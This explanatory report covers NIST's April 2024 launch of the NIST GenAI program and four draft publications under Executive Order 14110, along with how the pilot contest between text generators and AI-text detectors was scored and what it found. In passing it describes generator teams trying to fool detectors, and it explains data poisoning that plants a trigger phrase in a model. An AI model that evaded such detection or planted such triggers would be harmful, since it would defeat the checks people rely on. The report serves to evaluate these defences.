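# The launch of NIST GenAI in April 2024 and the executive order drafts released with it

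## What the executive order required and what was announced on 29 April 2024

NIST GenAI is a US government program for testing AI systems that generate content and systems that try to detect AI-generated content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced it on 29 April 2024. The same day, NIST released drafts of four publications: a guide to the risks of generative AI, a guide to developing AI software securely, an overview of ways to label and detect AI-generated content, and a plan for international AI standards. The program and the drafts were responses to tasks that President Joe Biden had set six months earlier in Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies instructions on AI.

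NIST is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market. Firms follow its guidance voluntarily or because another body requires it. Its main AI document before 2024, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, is voluntary.

The order mostly left that arrangement alone. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) asked NIST for guidelines and best practices that would encourage industry to agree on standards. In at least two places, though, it tied NIST's work to requirements or steps toward them. Developers of the most powerful models had to report the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) to the government, and those tests were to follow NIST's guidance once NIST had written it. None of the four April drafts was that guidance. The Department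 of Homeland Security also had to incorporate the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and the White House was then to coordinate steps toward making parts of those guidelines mandatory.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked how agencies carried out the order. The institute was to help develop standards for testing AI models and give researchers places to test them. Raimondo named its leadership in February 2024. NIST GenAI belongs to a different part of the agency, a division of the Information Technology Laboratory, according to NIST's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program (GenAI)*. The program's link to the institute was a promise that its work would help inform the institute's.

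### The tasks and their deadlines

Section 4.1(a) of the order gave NIST a single deadline of 270 days for several jobs:

- write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI (4.1(a)(i)(A));
- write a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's existing set of practices for reducing vulnerabilities in software, to cover generative AI and "dual-use foundation models" (4.1(a)(i)(B));
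- launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, above all those that could cause harm, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the examples (4.1(a)(i)(C));
- set guidelines for red-teaming, and help make testing environments available (4.1(a)(ii)).

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data and can be used in a wide range of settings. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that meets these criteria is covered even if it has safeguards.

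Section 4.5(a) dealt with synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI has created or altered. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to send the White House a report on existing and possible methods for tracing where content came from, labeling and detecting synthetic content, preventing AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and testing the software used for these purposes. Commerce then had 180 days to turn the report into guidance, and the White House budget office had another 180 days after that to tell agencies how to label their own official content.

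Section 11(b)(i), finally, gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to establish a plan for working with other countries on AI standards.

Accounts of the launch differ on when the order's 180-day mark fell. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Counting from that date, and including the leap day in February, day 180 was Saturday, 27 April 2024, day 240 was 26 June and day 270 was 26 July. The announcement came on Monday, 29 April, which was day 182, so the Department of Commerce was correct to describe its release as "following the 180-day mark". The law firm Mintz's *Federal Agencies Take Sweeping Action on AI in Accordance with AI EO* (2024) also gives 27 April. Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, counted Monday as day 180 and wrote of a six-month deadline from the White House.

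These five items had no six-month deadline. NIST did have a separate 180-day task, which was to start working with industry on how companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA should screen their orders. NIST's *Initiate an effort to engage with industry and relevant stakeholders* records that on 16 February the agency announced a two-year agreement on this with a nonprofit, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium.

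The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), also published on 29 April, said that agencies had completed every 180-day action on schedule and listed the NIST drafts among the completed actions. NIST had released the drafts, but the final versions were not due for another two or three months.

| Item | Section of the order | Deadline | What appeared on 29 April |
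|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Day 270: 26 July 2024 | Initial public draft |
| Secure software practices for generative AI (SP 800-218A) | 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Day 270: 26 July 2024 | Initial public draft |
| Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content (NIST AI 100-4) | 4.5(a) | Day 240: 26 June 2024, for the report to the White House | Initial public draft of a companion to that report |
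| A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards (NIST AI 100-5) | 11(b)(i) | Day 270: 26 July 2024 | Initial public draft |
| NIST GenAI | 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Day 270: 26 July 2024 | Announcement of the program; registration for a pilot to open in May |

NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* lists the synthetic content draft under section 4.5(a), but Commerce described the draft as informing and complementing a separate report to the White House. Strictly speaking, then, the order did not set a date for the draft itself. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the final versions of the other three drafts to 26 July 2024, 270 days after the order and in line with their deadlines, and the final version of the synthetic content paper to 20 November.

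### What NIST drew on

Most of the public input came through a request for information. On 21 December 2023 NIST (2023) invited comments on its tasks under sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11, with a limit of 25 pages and a closing date of 2 February 2024. It preferred specific, actionable answers to general remarks about the difficulty of the problem. It asked how long watermarks last, including when someone reworks the material, how easily a malicious actor can get round a label, whether the risks of synthetic content change when anyone can download a model's weights, and whether small organizations can afford these techniques. On standards, it asked which kinds of AI system would benefit most from them and how the government could tell whether its international efforts were having any effect.

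NIST used the answers in its drafts on generative AI risk, synthetic content and standards. For the secure software draft, it relied on a virtual workshop held on 17 January 2024.

The Generative AI Profile also drew on NIST's public working group on generative AI, which had more than 2,500 members, described by Miller as volunteer technical experts. Commerce wrote that NIST had developed the profile "over the past year", which would mean the work began some months before the order. This early start helps explain how NIST could publish a full draft less than three months after the request for information closed. For this document, at least, the order seems to have set a deadline for work already under way.

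### The release and the comment period

Commerce announced four drafts, one new program, and the US Patent and Trademark Office's request for comment together. Raimondo said the announcement showed the department's openness to feedback and "tremendous progress" in a short time. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said new guidance was needed because generative AI carries risks "significantly different from those we see with traditional software". Locascio added that software makers could use the documents to learn about those risks and find ways to reduce them.

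The patent office asked for views by 29 July on a largely separate question, how AI affects whether an invention counts as obvious. An invention does not qualify for a US patent if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, given what was already known (the "prior art"). A person with good AI tools may find more things obvious, and it is unclear whether material produced by an AI system should count as prior art. The office had published guidance earlier in the year on inventions made with AI's help.

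Other agencies also reported work that day, including a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and guidance on AI in hiring, housing and public benefits.

All four NIST documents were initial public drafts, which NIST publishes for comment before it settles the final text. The comment period opened with the release, and NIST (2024) published a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 May. Anyone could comment by email, by post or through the government's regulations website until 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 2 June. NIST said it would publish the comments it received by then, would not treat any of them as confidential, and might ignore late ones. Commenters had 34 days from the release, or 26 from the notice, to respond to more than 200 pages. This was a short period, but the order's timetable left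 little room to extend it, since NIST had 54 days between the close of comments and day 270.

The notice covers only the four drafts. Commerce's headline had described both the drafts and the new measurement program, NIST GenAI, as "opening for public comment", but for NIST GenAI the release offered registration as a participant.

### Where NIST filed NIST GenAI

Commerce called the program part of NIST's response to the order without naming a section. NIST's web page *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks* lists the announcement under section 4.1(a)(i)(C), the task on evaluating capabilities that could cause harm. The page's heading combines that task with two others, on testing environments and red-teaming, so the classification is somewhat imprecise. Stanford HAI also linked the launch to 4.1(a)(i)(C) in its tracker and took it as a sign that work on that task was in progress.

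Judging by the order's examples, a contest about telling human from AI content does not fit the 4.1(a)(i)(C) task very well. Those examples, cybersecurity and biosecurity, are far from deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a summary. Commerce described the program's purpose differently, as promoting "information integrity" and the responsible use of digital content. NIST's December request for information also suggests a poor fit. For the 4.1(a)(i)(C) task, NIST listed topics that included weapons risks, help for hackers, bias, and the dangers of AI systems that control physical equipment. It put "detecting synthetic content" under section 4.5(a), next to the testing of detection software, so a contest for detectors looks like a natural response to that section.

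There is still a reasonable case for NIST's decision to file NIST GenAI under this requirement. The order asked NIST to launch an initiative, which is a low bar, and the words "such as" before cybersecurity and biosecurity leave room for other harms. The order's opening paragraph lists fraud and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use, and a system that can pass as human is useful for both. NIST GenAI was to test such systems, which it calls generators, along with systems that detect them, which it calls discriminators. Scoring generators on how well they pass as human measures a capability through which AI could cause harm, and scoring discriminators measures a defense. The lists in NIST's December request were also explicitly incomplete.

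The generator half of the program only loosely fits 4.1(a)(i)(C), and the discriminator half fits better under 4.5(a). As announced, NIST GenAI could not supply benchmarks for the two fields that the order singled out. NIST later listed other work under the same heading, including ARIA, a program launched on 28 May 2024 to test AI in conditions closer to real use, and Dioptra, free software released on 26 July for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system. It also listed a July draft on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, which directly addressed weapons and cyberattacks but offered guidance on managing the risks rather than benchmarks.

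President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, after all four documents were final. Later that year the US AI Safety Institute, whose work NIST GenAI was meant to inform, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

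## How NIST GenAI was designed and what its pilot produced

The Department of Commerce announced NIST GenAI as a series of "challenge problems" that would measure what generative AI can and cannot do. Commerce did not define the "information integrity" that the program was to promote, but it gave a more concrete goal of helping people tell whether a person or an AI had made a given text, image, video or audio recording. Commerce said the program would begin with a pilot to study how human and synthetic content differ.

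In an FAQ last updated on 21 June 2024, NIST (2024) said the pilot's main purpose was to build and test the infrastructure for evaluating generators and discriminators. Measuring their performance was a secondary objective, and NIST called that assessment "preliminary". In the next stage, NIST would also assess whether AI-made content is plausible.

### How the contest worked

The pilot's task was summarizing news. Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, the program's final report on the pilot (NIST AI 700-1), describe the steps:

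1. NIST gives each generator team a set of topics. A topic is a short statement of what someone needs to know, and about 25 newswire articles come with it.
2. The team's system writes a summary of at most 250 words for each topic, with no human help. The imagined reader is a senior analyst who has a decision to make.
3. NIST mixes these summaries with human ones. Four different people have summarized each topic.
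4. Discriminator teams receive the mixed summaries without the source articles. For each summary their system returns a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means that AI is more likely to have written it.
5. NIST compares the numbers with the truth and posts the results on a leaderboard. Both sides can then improve their systems for the next round.

NIST calls this a "cat-and-mouse" framework. According to the FAQ, generator teams try to lower the discriminators' AUC (area under the curve, explained below) and discriminator teams try to raise it. On its *GenAI* page for the pilot, as it stood when registration opened, NIST said it included generator teams so that their summaries would keep the test material up to date as the technology improved.

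The source material was old. A sample summary that NIST showed at a webinar in July 2024 covers events from 1996 to 1998. In the summary, "AI" evidently stands for Amnesty International, which accuses the Kenyan police of torture.

The first discriminator round began before any generator team had submitted summaries, so NIST made the AI summaries for that round itself, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It used the generator teams' first summaries in the second discriminator round and their next ones in the third.

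### How NIST scored the discriminators

AUC is the chance that a discriminator gives a random AI-made item a higher score than a random human-made one. Suppose a discriminator scores six summaries. The three that AI wrote get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three that people wrote get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The AI summary scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of an AI summary and a human one (the exception is 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

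The Brier score treats each number as a stated probability and averages the squared errors, so lower is better. The right answer is 1 for an AI summary and 0 for a human one. In the example the errors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the AI summaries and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 for the human ones:

(0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) / 6 = 0.95 / 6 ≈ 0.158

A discriminator that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

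AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the discriminator in the example halved all its scores, its AUC would still be 0.89, but its highest score would be 0.45, so a teacher or editor who treated anything above 0.5 as AI-written would catch nothing. Its Brier score would rise to about 0.248, almost the same as the 0.25 for the discriminator that always answers 0.5. The Brier score alone therefore can't distinguish a discriminator that ranks texts well but is poorly calibrated from one that can't rank them at all.

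NIST also split the Brier score into BrierT, the average squared error on AI summaries ("targets"), and BrierN, the average squared error on human ones. In the example, these are about 0.153 and 0.163. The split matters because NIST's last test set held 1,503 AI summaries and only 180 human ones. A discriminator that answered 1 every time would misjudge every human summary and still have a plain average error of 0.107, lower than that of the discriminator in the example. Giving the two halves equal weight, which Iyer and colleagues describe as customary, raises its error to 0.5.

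Asking generators to push AUC as low as possible is a problem because AI text that can't be told apart from human text gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC near 0 means that the discriminator separates the two almost perfectly but has the labels the wrong way round, so anyone who noticed could reverse the scores and get an AUC near 1. Iyer and colleagues accepted both 0.5 and values near 0 as success for a generator, on the grounds that misleading a discriminator matters for security. In its plan for the next text challenge, NIST (2026) changed the target to 0.5 and described very low values as "an artifact of over-deception".

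Neither measure assesses the quality of a summary. A generator that copied sentences from the news articles might score well because discriminators would be judging human-written text. NIST checked summaries for toxic language and compared each one with its source articles, but the published analysis uses AUC and the two Brier scores.

### Who could enter and what they could claim

NIST accepted organizations but not individuals. Foreign organizations could apply, though they might need approval from NIST's international affairs office. Every team signed an agreement on how it would use NIST's data. Generator teams also signed a second agreement on handing over their summaries, and NIST allowed no changes to the wording of that agreement. In slides dated 8 July 2024, NIST (2024) estimated that approval would take one or two days for a discriminator team and one or two weeks for a generator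 team.

The leaderboard was anonymous, so teams could compare their results with others' without knowing who the others were. NIST barred teams from using their results to suggest that it endorsed or recommended their systems. Teams could publish their results in academic work if they included the exact test conditions and the other teams' results. By June 2026, NIST's participation rules allowed it to name teams next to their rankings but still barred teams from using the rankings in advertising.

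According to the FAQ, bias, fairness, uncertainty measurement and provenance methods such as watermarks were out of scope at this stage. The pilot therefore could not show whether a discriminator mislabels human writing as AI-generated more often for some groups of writers than for others.

The launch nominally included images. On 6 May, THE Journal's *NIST Introduces National Generative AI Testing Program* (2024) reported that a similar challenge for text-to-image models would start soon. The plan for discriminator teams, *2024 NIST Generative AI (GenAI)* (Lee, Awad and colleagues, 2024), listed "text-to-image" as a keyword but limited the pilot to text. In July, NIST still described the image task, which was to involve mugshots and artwork, as "coming soon". It later wrote a plan for an image pilot in 2025.

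### The timetable and the turnout

At the launch, the news site TechCrunch reported that NIST would open registration on 1 May 2024, close the first of two rounds on 2 August, and release final results in February 2025. Generators ended up with two rounds and discriminators with three. The last submissions came in on 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump rescinded the order that had prompted the program. Lee and Iyer (2025) presented the findings in *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* at a workshop on 26 March, and the full report followed in June. The results were one month late and the report four, a small delay for a first attempt with an added round.

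Turnout was a bigger problem. Lee and Iyer counted 172 registrants from 83 organizations, but only 13 teams submitted anything, four of them in both roles. Six teams entered as generators and sent 48 valid submissions, but only three returned for the second generator round. Eleven teams entered as discriminators, six from industry, four from academia and one from government. Eight of these took part in the second round and six in the third. NIST's count of seven for the third round includes its own baseline system, as does the total of 348 valid discriminator submissions.

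| Discriminator round | AI summaries | Human summaries | Outside teams | Submissions | Discriminator win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 50 | 52% |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 137 | 56% |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 6 | 161, one of them NIST's | 76% |

### What the pilot found

Iyer and colleagues concluded that discriminators remain "reasonably effective", with very large differences between systems. Some discriminators detected output from almost every generator, but most failed to identify the output of certain generators as AI-generated.

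Discriminators' results already varied widely in the first round, when the only AI summaries were ones NIST had generated with GPT models. One academic team's submission rated every GPT-4 summary as more likely to be AI-generated than any human one, for an AUC of 1. Another submission from the same team gave practically everything a score of zero, and against GPT-3.5 it had an AUC of 0.48 and the worst possible BrierT. AUC values did not differ significantly between GPT-3.5 and the more advanced GPT-4 (p = 0.11).

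In the third round, one company's submission had an AUC of 0.997 against seven submissions from a generator team and caught every AI summary in them. Against two other submissions from the same team, its AUC was 0.497 and it caught none. Its BrierN was 0.0056, which is what a discriminator would get if it answered only 0 or 1 and wrongly flagged one human summary out of 180. A system can therefore look nearly perfect and rarely flag human writing, yet fail completely when a generator's output changes. This result fits the observation by Iyer and colleagues, in their survey of earlier research, that detectors are often tied to particular generators.

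Another company made a single submission in the round, and it did much better across the board. Iyer and colleagues list 41 pairings in which a discriminator had an AUC of at least 0.995 and very low Brier scores on both human and AI text. That submission accounts for 26 of them, including the one with GPT-4. In another 27 pairings, by contrast, the AUC was 0.5 or less and the discriminator was almost certain that the AI summaries were human. The lowest AUC was 0.0083, which clearly came from a discriminator with its labels reversed.

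Discriminators' win rate against generators rose from 52% to 56% and then 76%. Lee and Iyer counted a win when a discriminator's AUC against a generator was above 0.5 and its BrierT was below 0.25. These thresholds are low, and the definition leaves out BrierN, so a discriminator is penalized little for labeling human writing as AI-generated. One first-round submission easily won against GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.968 and a BrierT of 0.019, but its BrierN was 0.234, so on human text it was barely better than answering 0.5 every time.

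Iyer and colleagues also found that AUC values rose from round to round. They read this as a sign of general improvement, while acknowledging that the test sets differed. Other explanations are hard to rule out:

- Five of the 11 teams had left by the third round. If the weaker ones were more likely to leave, the average would rise without any system improving.
- Three teams made 150 of the 161 submissions in that round, and one company alone made 92. The pooled figures mostly describe those three.
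- The third test set reused all 530 summaries from the second. NIST kept the answers secret, but its leaderboard updated after every scored submission, so a team that submitted often could learn which changes helped.

But generator teams had also had a chance to adapt, which should have made the last round harder, so some of the gain is probably real. Following the same teams on the same summaries would show more clearly how much, but Iyer and colleagues left that detailed analysis to a later publication.

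NIST's Lee and Iyer cautioned that the results do not necessarily carry over to real use, and said they were presenting only descriptive statistics. They noted that some submissions were not "real", such as one that scored every summary as 1, and they wanted more developers of the most advanced models to take part. Iyer and colleagues add that summaries of news articles are a narrow sample of writing. The pilot also assumed that each text was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. This excludes text that a person drafts and a chatbot polishes, which is a large omission for anyone hoping to use these systems on students' essays or job applications.

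In July 2024 NIST planned to compare human judges with automated discriminators, but the pilot report has scores only for the automated ones. Commerce had also said the pilot would seek to understand how human and AI-generated content differ, but Iyer and colleagues do not identify which features distinguish AI-generated text. They list more than half a dozen measures of wording and quality that might help, and say they intend to investigate them.

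### The program in late 2026

The *2025 NIST GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Seo, Iyer and Lee, 2025) added a test of believability to the text challenge, asking discriminators to predict how believable ordinary readers will find a text. It also added "prompters", teams that write instructions to make a generator produce either accurate text or persuasive falsehoods. NIST's February 2026 plan scheduled the challenge to end on 30 October. By June, according to NIST's *GenAI* page for the challenge, the agency had moved the trial run to September and October and had no dates for the main phases. On 25 October the program's home page listed the text challenge as "ongoing", along with a new one on image watermarks, which had been out of scope in 2024. The plan for the watermark challenge was still to come, and image and audio challenges were listed as upcoming. The home page also describes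 NIST GenAI as "an super intelligence testing and evaluation" program. The wording follows Trump's order of 29 September 2026 telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on their websites and in other non-statutory documents. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems.

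## What the four draft publications contained

The four draft publications were full texts that organizations could start to use in April 2024, when NIST GenAI was still a plan. AI 600-1 and SP 800-218A are long lists of recommended actions to choose from, AI 100-4 surveys technical methods, and AI 100-5 is a plan.

### AI 600-1: the risks of generative AI

The Generative AI Profile is for organizations that develop, buy or use generative AI. A NIST profile applies the AI RMF to a particular setting. The law firm Hunton's summary, *NIST Generative AI Profile Highlights Actions for Addressing Data Protection Risks*, describes this one as cross-sector, so a hospital and a bank would use the same text.

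NIST first describes risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It then lists actions under the AI RMF's four functions: Govern (policies and responsibilities), Map (what the system is for and what could go wrong), Measure (testing) and Manage (acting on the results).

Accounts of the draft disagree about the number of risks. Commerce's release gave 13 and some other accounts gave 10, but Hunton and Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks* both counted 12, which looks right. *GAI Risk Management*, an online set of tables that follows the draft's wording, has 12 headings:

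- CBRN information (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons)
- confabulation (false content that a system presents with confidence)
- dangerous or violent recommendations
- data privacy
- environmental (such as the energy that models consume)
- human-AI configuration (for example, people trusting a system too much)
- information integrity (including disinformation)
- information security (including help for hackers)
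- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- toxicity, bias and homogenization (outputs becoming too alike)
- value chain and component integration (flaws in data or software from other suppliers)

Commerce may have arrived at its figure of 13 by splitting one of the compound headings. The final version also has 12 risks, though NIST renamed several. For example, "Toxicity, bias and homogenization" became "harmful bias or homogenization". NIST also cut the list of actions from over 400 in the draft to just over 200.

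One risk is confabulation, as when a legal chatbot cites a court case that does not exist. In the final version, one of the actions for this risk is MS-2.5-003, which is to review and verify the sources and citations in the system's output, both before release and during later monitoring. "MS" stands for Measure, and 2.5 is the part of the AI RMF about showing that a system is valid and reliable. A law firm could carry out this action by looking up every case in a sample of answers.

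The firm would still have to decide how many answers to check and how many invented cases are too many. NIST sets no pass mark and does not rank the actions by importance. In the final version, NIST explains that its working group considered only governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, so most of the actions deal with those subjects. Only a handful concern environmental harm. NIST said that future revisions would add risks and actions.

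### SP 800-218A: secure development of AI models

NIST did suggest priorities for software security. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) is for organizations that develop models, build software on top of them, or buy the resulting products. It supplements the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), and Booth and colleagues warn against using the supplement alone.

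The supplement exists because code and data are less clearly separated in AI than in ordinary software. An attacker usually needs access to a program's code to change its behavior, but with a model, changing the training data can be enough. Some models are also too complex to inspect thoroughly afterwards.

Most of the document is a table with five columns. The row on checking training data, which has no counterpart in the original SSDF, shows how it works:

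| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Practice | PW.3: confirm the integrity of data before using it to train, test, fine-tune or align a model |
| Task | PW.3.1: analyze the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, and reduce the risks as necessary |
| Priority | High |
| Advice specific to AI | Verify where the data came from, if known, and that it is intact; choose suitable methods, such as anomaly detection and filtering; consider having a person examine it |
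| References | Pointers to related guidance |

Poisoning means planting examples that teach a model something harmful, such as to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Homogeneity is a problem because a model trained on very uniform data may perform badly on anything else. A task rated "High" is critically important compared with the others, although Booth and colleagues present the ratings as a starting point for organizations to set their own. Each piece of advice is also labeled R for something an organization should do, C for something it should consider, or N for a note. A buyer could therefore write "PW.3.1.R1" into a contract to identify a specific recommendation.

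In their voluntary guide, Booth and colleagues recommend that developers allow only indirect access to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and consider preventing all human access to them. For additional protection, they list encryption, approval by more than one person and computers with no network connection.

The document covers development, including building a model into other software, but not deployment or operation, so it doesn't explain how to watch for attacks on a chatbot already in use. Its treatment of bias is slightly inconsistent. Booth and colleagues say they address only cybersecurity and give bias as an example of a different kind of risk, yet one of their high-priority tasks is to look for bias in training data. They don't provide worked examples of how to carry out the advice, though NIST was considering adding some in a future version.

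The draft *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A) acknowledges that model weights are harder to track than source code. Developers can track every change to source code, but weights take their final form only after training and fine-tuning, and nobody can fully trace how the data and the process produced them. The draft advises developers to secure what they can and document the rest.

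### AI 100-4: labeling and detecting synthetic content

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) surveys methods that developers, publishers, online platforms and investigators might use, without recommending a particular one. It is separate from the report that the Commerce Department had to submit to the White House.

NIST divides the methods into two families. Provenance tracking records where content came from and how it has changed, and it works for both real and synthetic photographs. Detection is used to assess whether an item is synthetic.

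A watermark is a mark embedded in the content. It may be visible, like an icon on a picture, or covert, like a pattern in the pixels or word choices that only software can detect. It stays with the content when someone copies it into a new file, which is its main strength. Its main weakness is that people can remove it, for instance by editing an image or paraphrasing a text. NIST observes that a bigger icon is harder to remove but also spoils more of the picture. A covert watermark avoids that problem but helps only people who have the software to read it.

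Metadata is information attached to a file, such as who made it, when and with what program. It can hold a much fuller history than a watermark, and a digital signature can show whether anyone has altered the record. But metadata is easy to lose, because screenshots don't capture it and some platforms strip it from uploaded files.

Both methods depend on the cooperation of content creators. NIST describes provenance tracking as potentially useful for "resourced good faith actors", and found that the main adopters were large software and media companies, mostly for images and video. While adoption remains this limited, people can infer little from a missing label about whether an item is real.

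Detectors are useful because they can work on unlabeled content, including content from someone trying to deceive. NIST's main reservation in the draft was that the public may find their results hard to interpret. It thought detectors were better suited to trained analysts, social media platforms and specialized civil society groups. In the later NIST GenAI pilot, some detectors failed completely on the output of particular generators. The pilot tested only what AI 100-4 calls automated content-based detection. The paper also counts reading a watermark and having people help with the judgment as forms of detection.

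For high-risk uses such as election security, NIST recommends combining methods. It also warns that transparency can create false trust. A genuine news photograph with perfect metadata can still mislead if someone presents it as a picture of a different event.

Disinformation does its harm when it spreads, so a label saying that AI made it may reach people in time. But an abusive image of a real person is harmful as soon as it exists, and a label does not undo that. NIST therefore devotes a section to preventing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images by removing such material from training data, blocking requests for it and filtering what a model produces. The section also covers red-teaming and hashing. A hash is a kind of digital fingerprint that lets a platform recognize copies of an image that someone has already confirmed as abusive, but not identify new ones.

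It was unclear how well these safeguards work, and NIST asked commenters for evidence, including on how they work for open as opposed to closed models. The difference matters because people who run a downloaded model can often switch off the filters on requests and outputs. The draft was also unfinished in places. NIST referred readers to the Generative AI Profile and to guidelines on red-teaming for more specific controls, but the footnote for each read "TBA".

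### AI 100-5: a plan for international standards

Technical standards might fill several of the gaps in the other drafts, such as the lack of agreed tests. A standard is a document of rules or guidelines that a recognized body has approved by consensus. Companies usually adopt standards voluntarily, although governments sometimes write them into regulations.

NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) is for everyone in the United States who helps to write them, including companies, universities and civil society groups. The federal government is only one participant in a system that the private sector leads. NIST sorted possible topics into three groups according to need, urgency, the effect that global involvement would have and the maturity of the technical foundations:

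- Urgently needed and ready for standardization. Terminology is an example. If two countries both require "red-teaming" but mean different things by it, a company may have to test its model twice.
- Needed, but requiring more scientific work. This group includes the energy consumption of AI models.
- Needed, but requiring significant foundational work. Here NIST put techniques for explaining why a model produced a particular output.

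NIST included the lower groups because it was wary of setting standards too early. A standard that gets ahead of the science, it wrote, "may prove unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". For example, a standard could require an explanation for every decision an AI system makes. If nobody can check whether the explanations are true, companies will produce plausible ones and buyers will trust them more than they should.

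NIST puts ways of showing where digital content came from, including synthetic content, in the "ready" group. That choice is open to question, because AI 100-4 describes the use of these methods against the harms of synthetic content as "still relatively new". The two positions are compatible if the standard is for something like a metadata format, which engineers can settle before anyone knows whether labels change what people believe. NIST also concedes that parts of some "ready" topics need more study first. It puts methods for testing AI in the "ready" group, but datasets for testing, such as NIST GenAI's mixed human and AI summaries, in the second group.

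The plan recommends research to prepare for standards, training for people new to the process, and help for participants from more countries. It also sets some priorities for government agencies, such as bringing up AI standards in diplomatic meetings. A report to the president on the agencies' actions was due within 180 days of the final version. The deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after President Trump rescinded the order that required the report.

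### What became of the four documents

| Document | Final version | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | 26 July 2024 | No revised version known; NIST is revising the AI RMF, its parent document |
| SP 800-218A | 26 July 2024 | Final version still stands; NIST has planned further security guidance that draws on it |
| AI 100-4 | 20 November 2024 | No later version known |
| AI 100-5 | 26 July 2024 | NIST issued an edited version in April 2025 |

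The end of Executive Order 14110 did not cancel any of these documents. SP 800-218A has a separate legal basis, since Booth and colleagues cite NIST's duties under a 2014 law on federal information security. In 2025 ExecutiveGov reported that NIST would draw on it for a series of "overlays", which are sets of security controls adapted to AI. SP 800-218A relies on NIST's AI 100-2 series for its account of attacks on AI, but the agency now calls that series "historical". The proposed successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Hamin and four co-authors, is a draft in a new series, SP 2400, and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

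AI 600-1 faces a more political revision. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. More than a year later, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page still listed the new version as in progress. NIST does not appear to have revised the profile either, since its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offered the July 2024 text in June 2026. The instruction covers only the AI RMF, but information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts are three of the profile's 12 risks. If NIST makes the two documents match, it will probably have to rewrite or drop parts of all three.

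The policy around the AI 100-5 plan has changed more clearly. NIST wrote in 2024 that countries would more readily adopt standards they saw as favoring no nation. According to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the administration now intends to use the US position in standards bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence". American delegates can pursue that aim and still write technically sound standards, but they may find it harder to persuade other countries that those standards are neutral.

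## How the press, commenters and AI safety readers responded

News stories mostly covered NIST GenAI, while the formal comments focused on the four drafts, the only part of the launch open for comment.

TechCrunch led with the program and was skeptical of the detection technology it would test. The article said that many services claim to detect deepfakes, but that studies and its own tests had found them "shaky at best", particularly on text. It also noted that this was NIST's first AI announcement since Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had joined the US AI Safety Institute.

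Christiano had once put the chance that AI development ends in humanity's destruction at 50%. Critics of the appointment, reportedly including scientists at NIST, feared that Christiano would steer the institute toward "fantasy scenarios" and away from more immediate risks. TechCrunch printed no reply from Christiano or NIST. The launch of NIST GenAI is almost no evidence of Christiano's influence because a different part of NIST runs the program, though its practical task of telling human summaries from AI ones gave the critics little support.

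FedScoop's *NIST launches GenAI evaluation program, releases draft publications on AI risks* covered the program and the drafts together, along with other agencies' releases from the same day, including guidance for federal workers who use generative AI and a guide to buying it. The article mostly followed the Commerce Department's announcement, as did SiliconANGLE's *NIST announces new initiative to create systems that can detect AI-generated content* (2024) and Campus Technology's *NIST Launches Generative AI Testing Program*. Campus Technology also wrote that the executive order required makers of language models to put guardrails in place, which overstates the order's reporting requirement.

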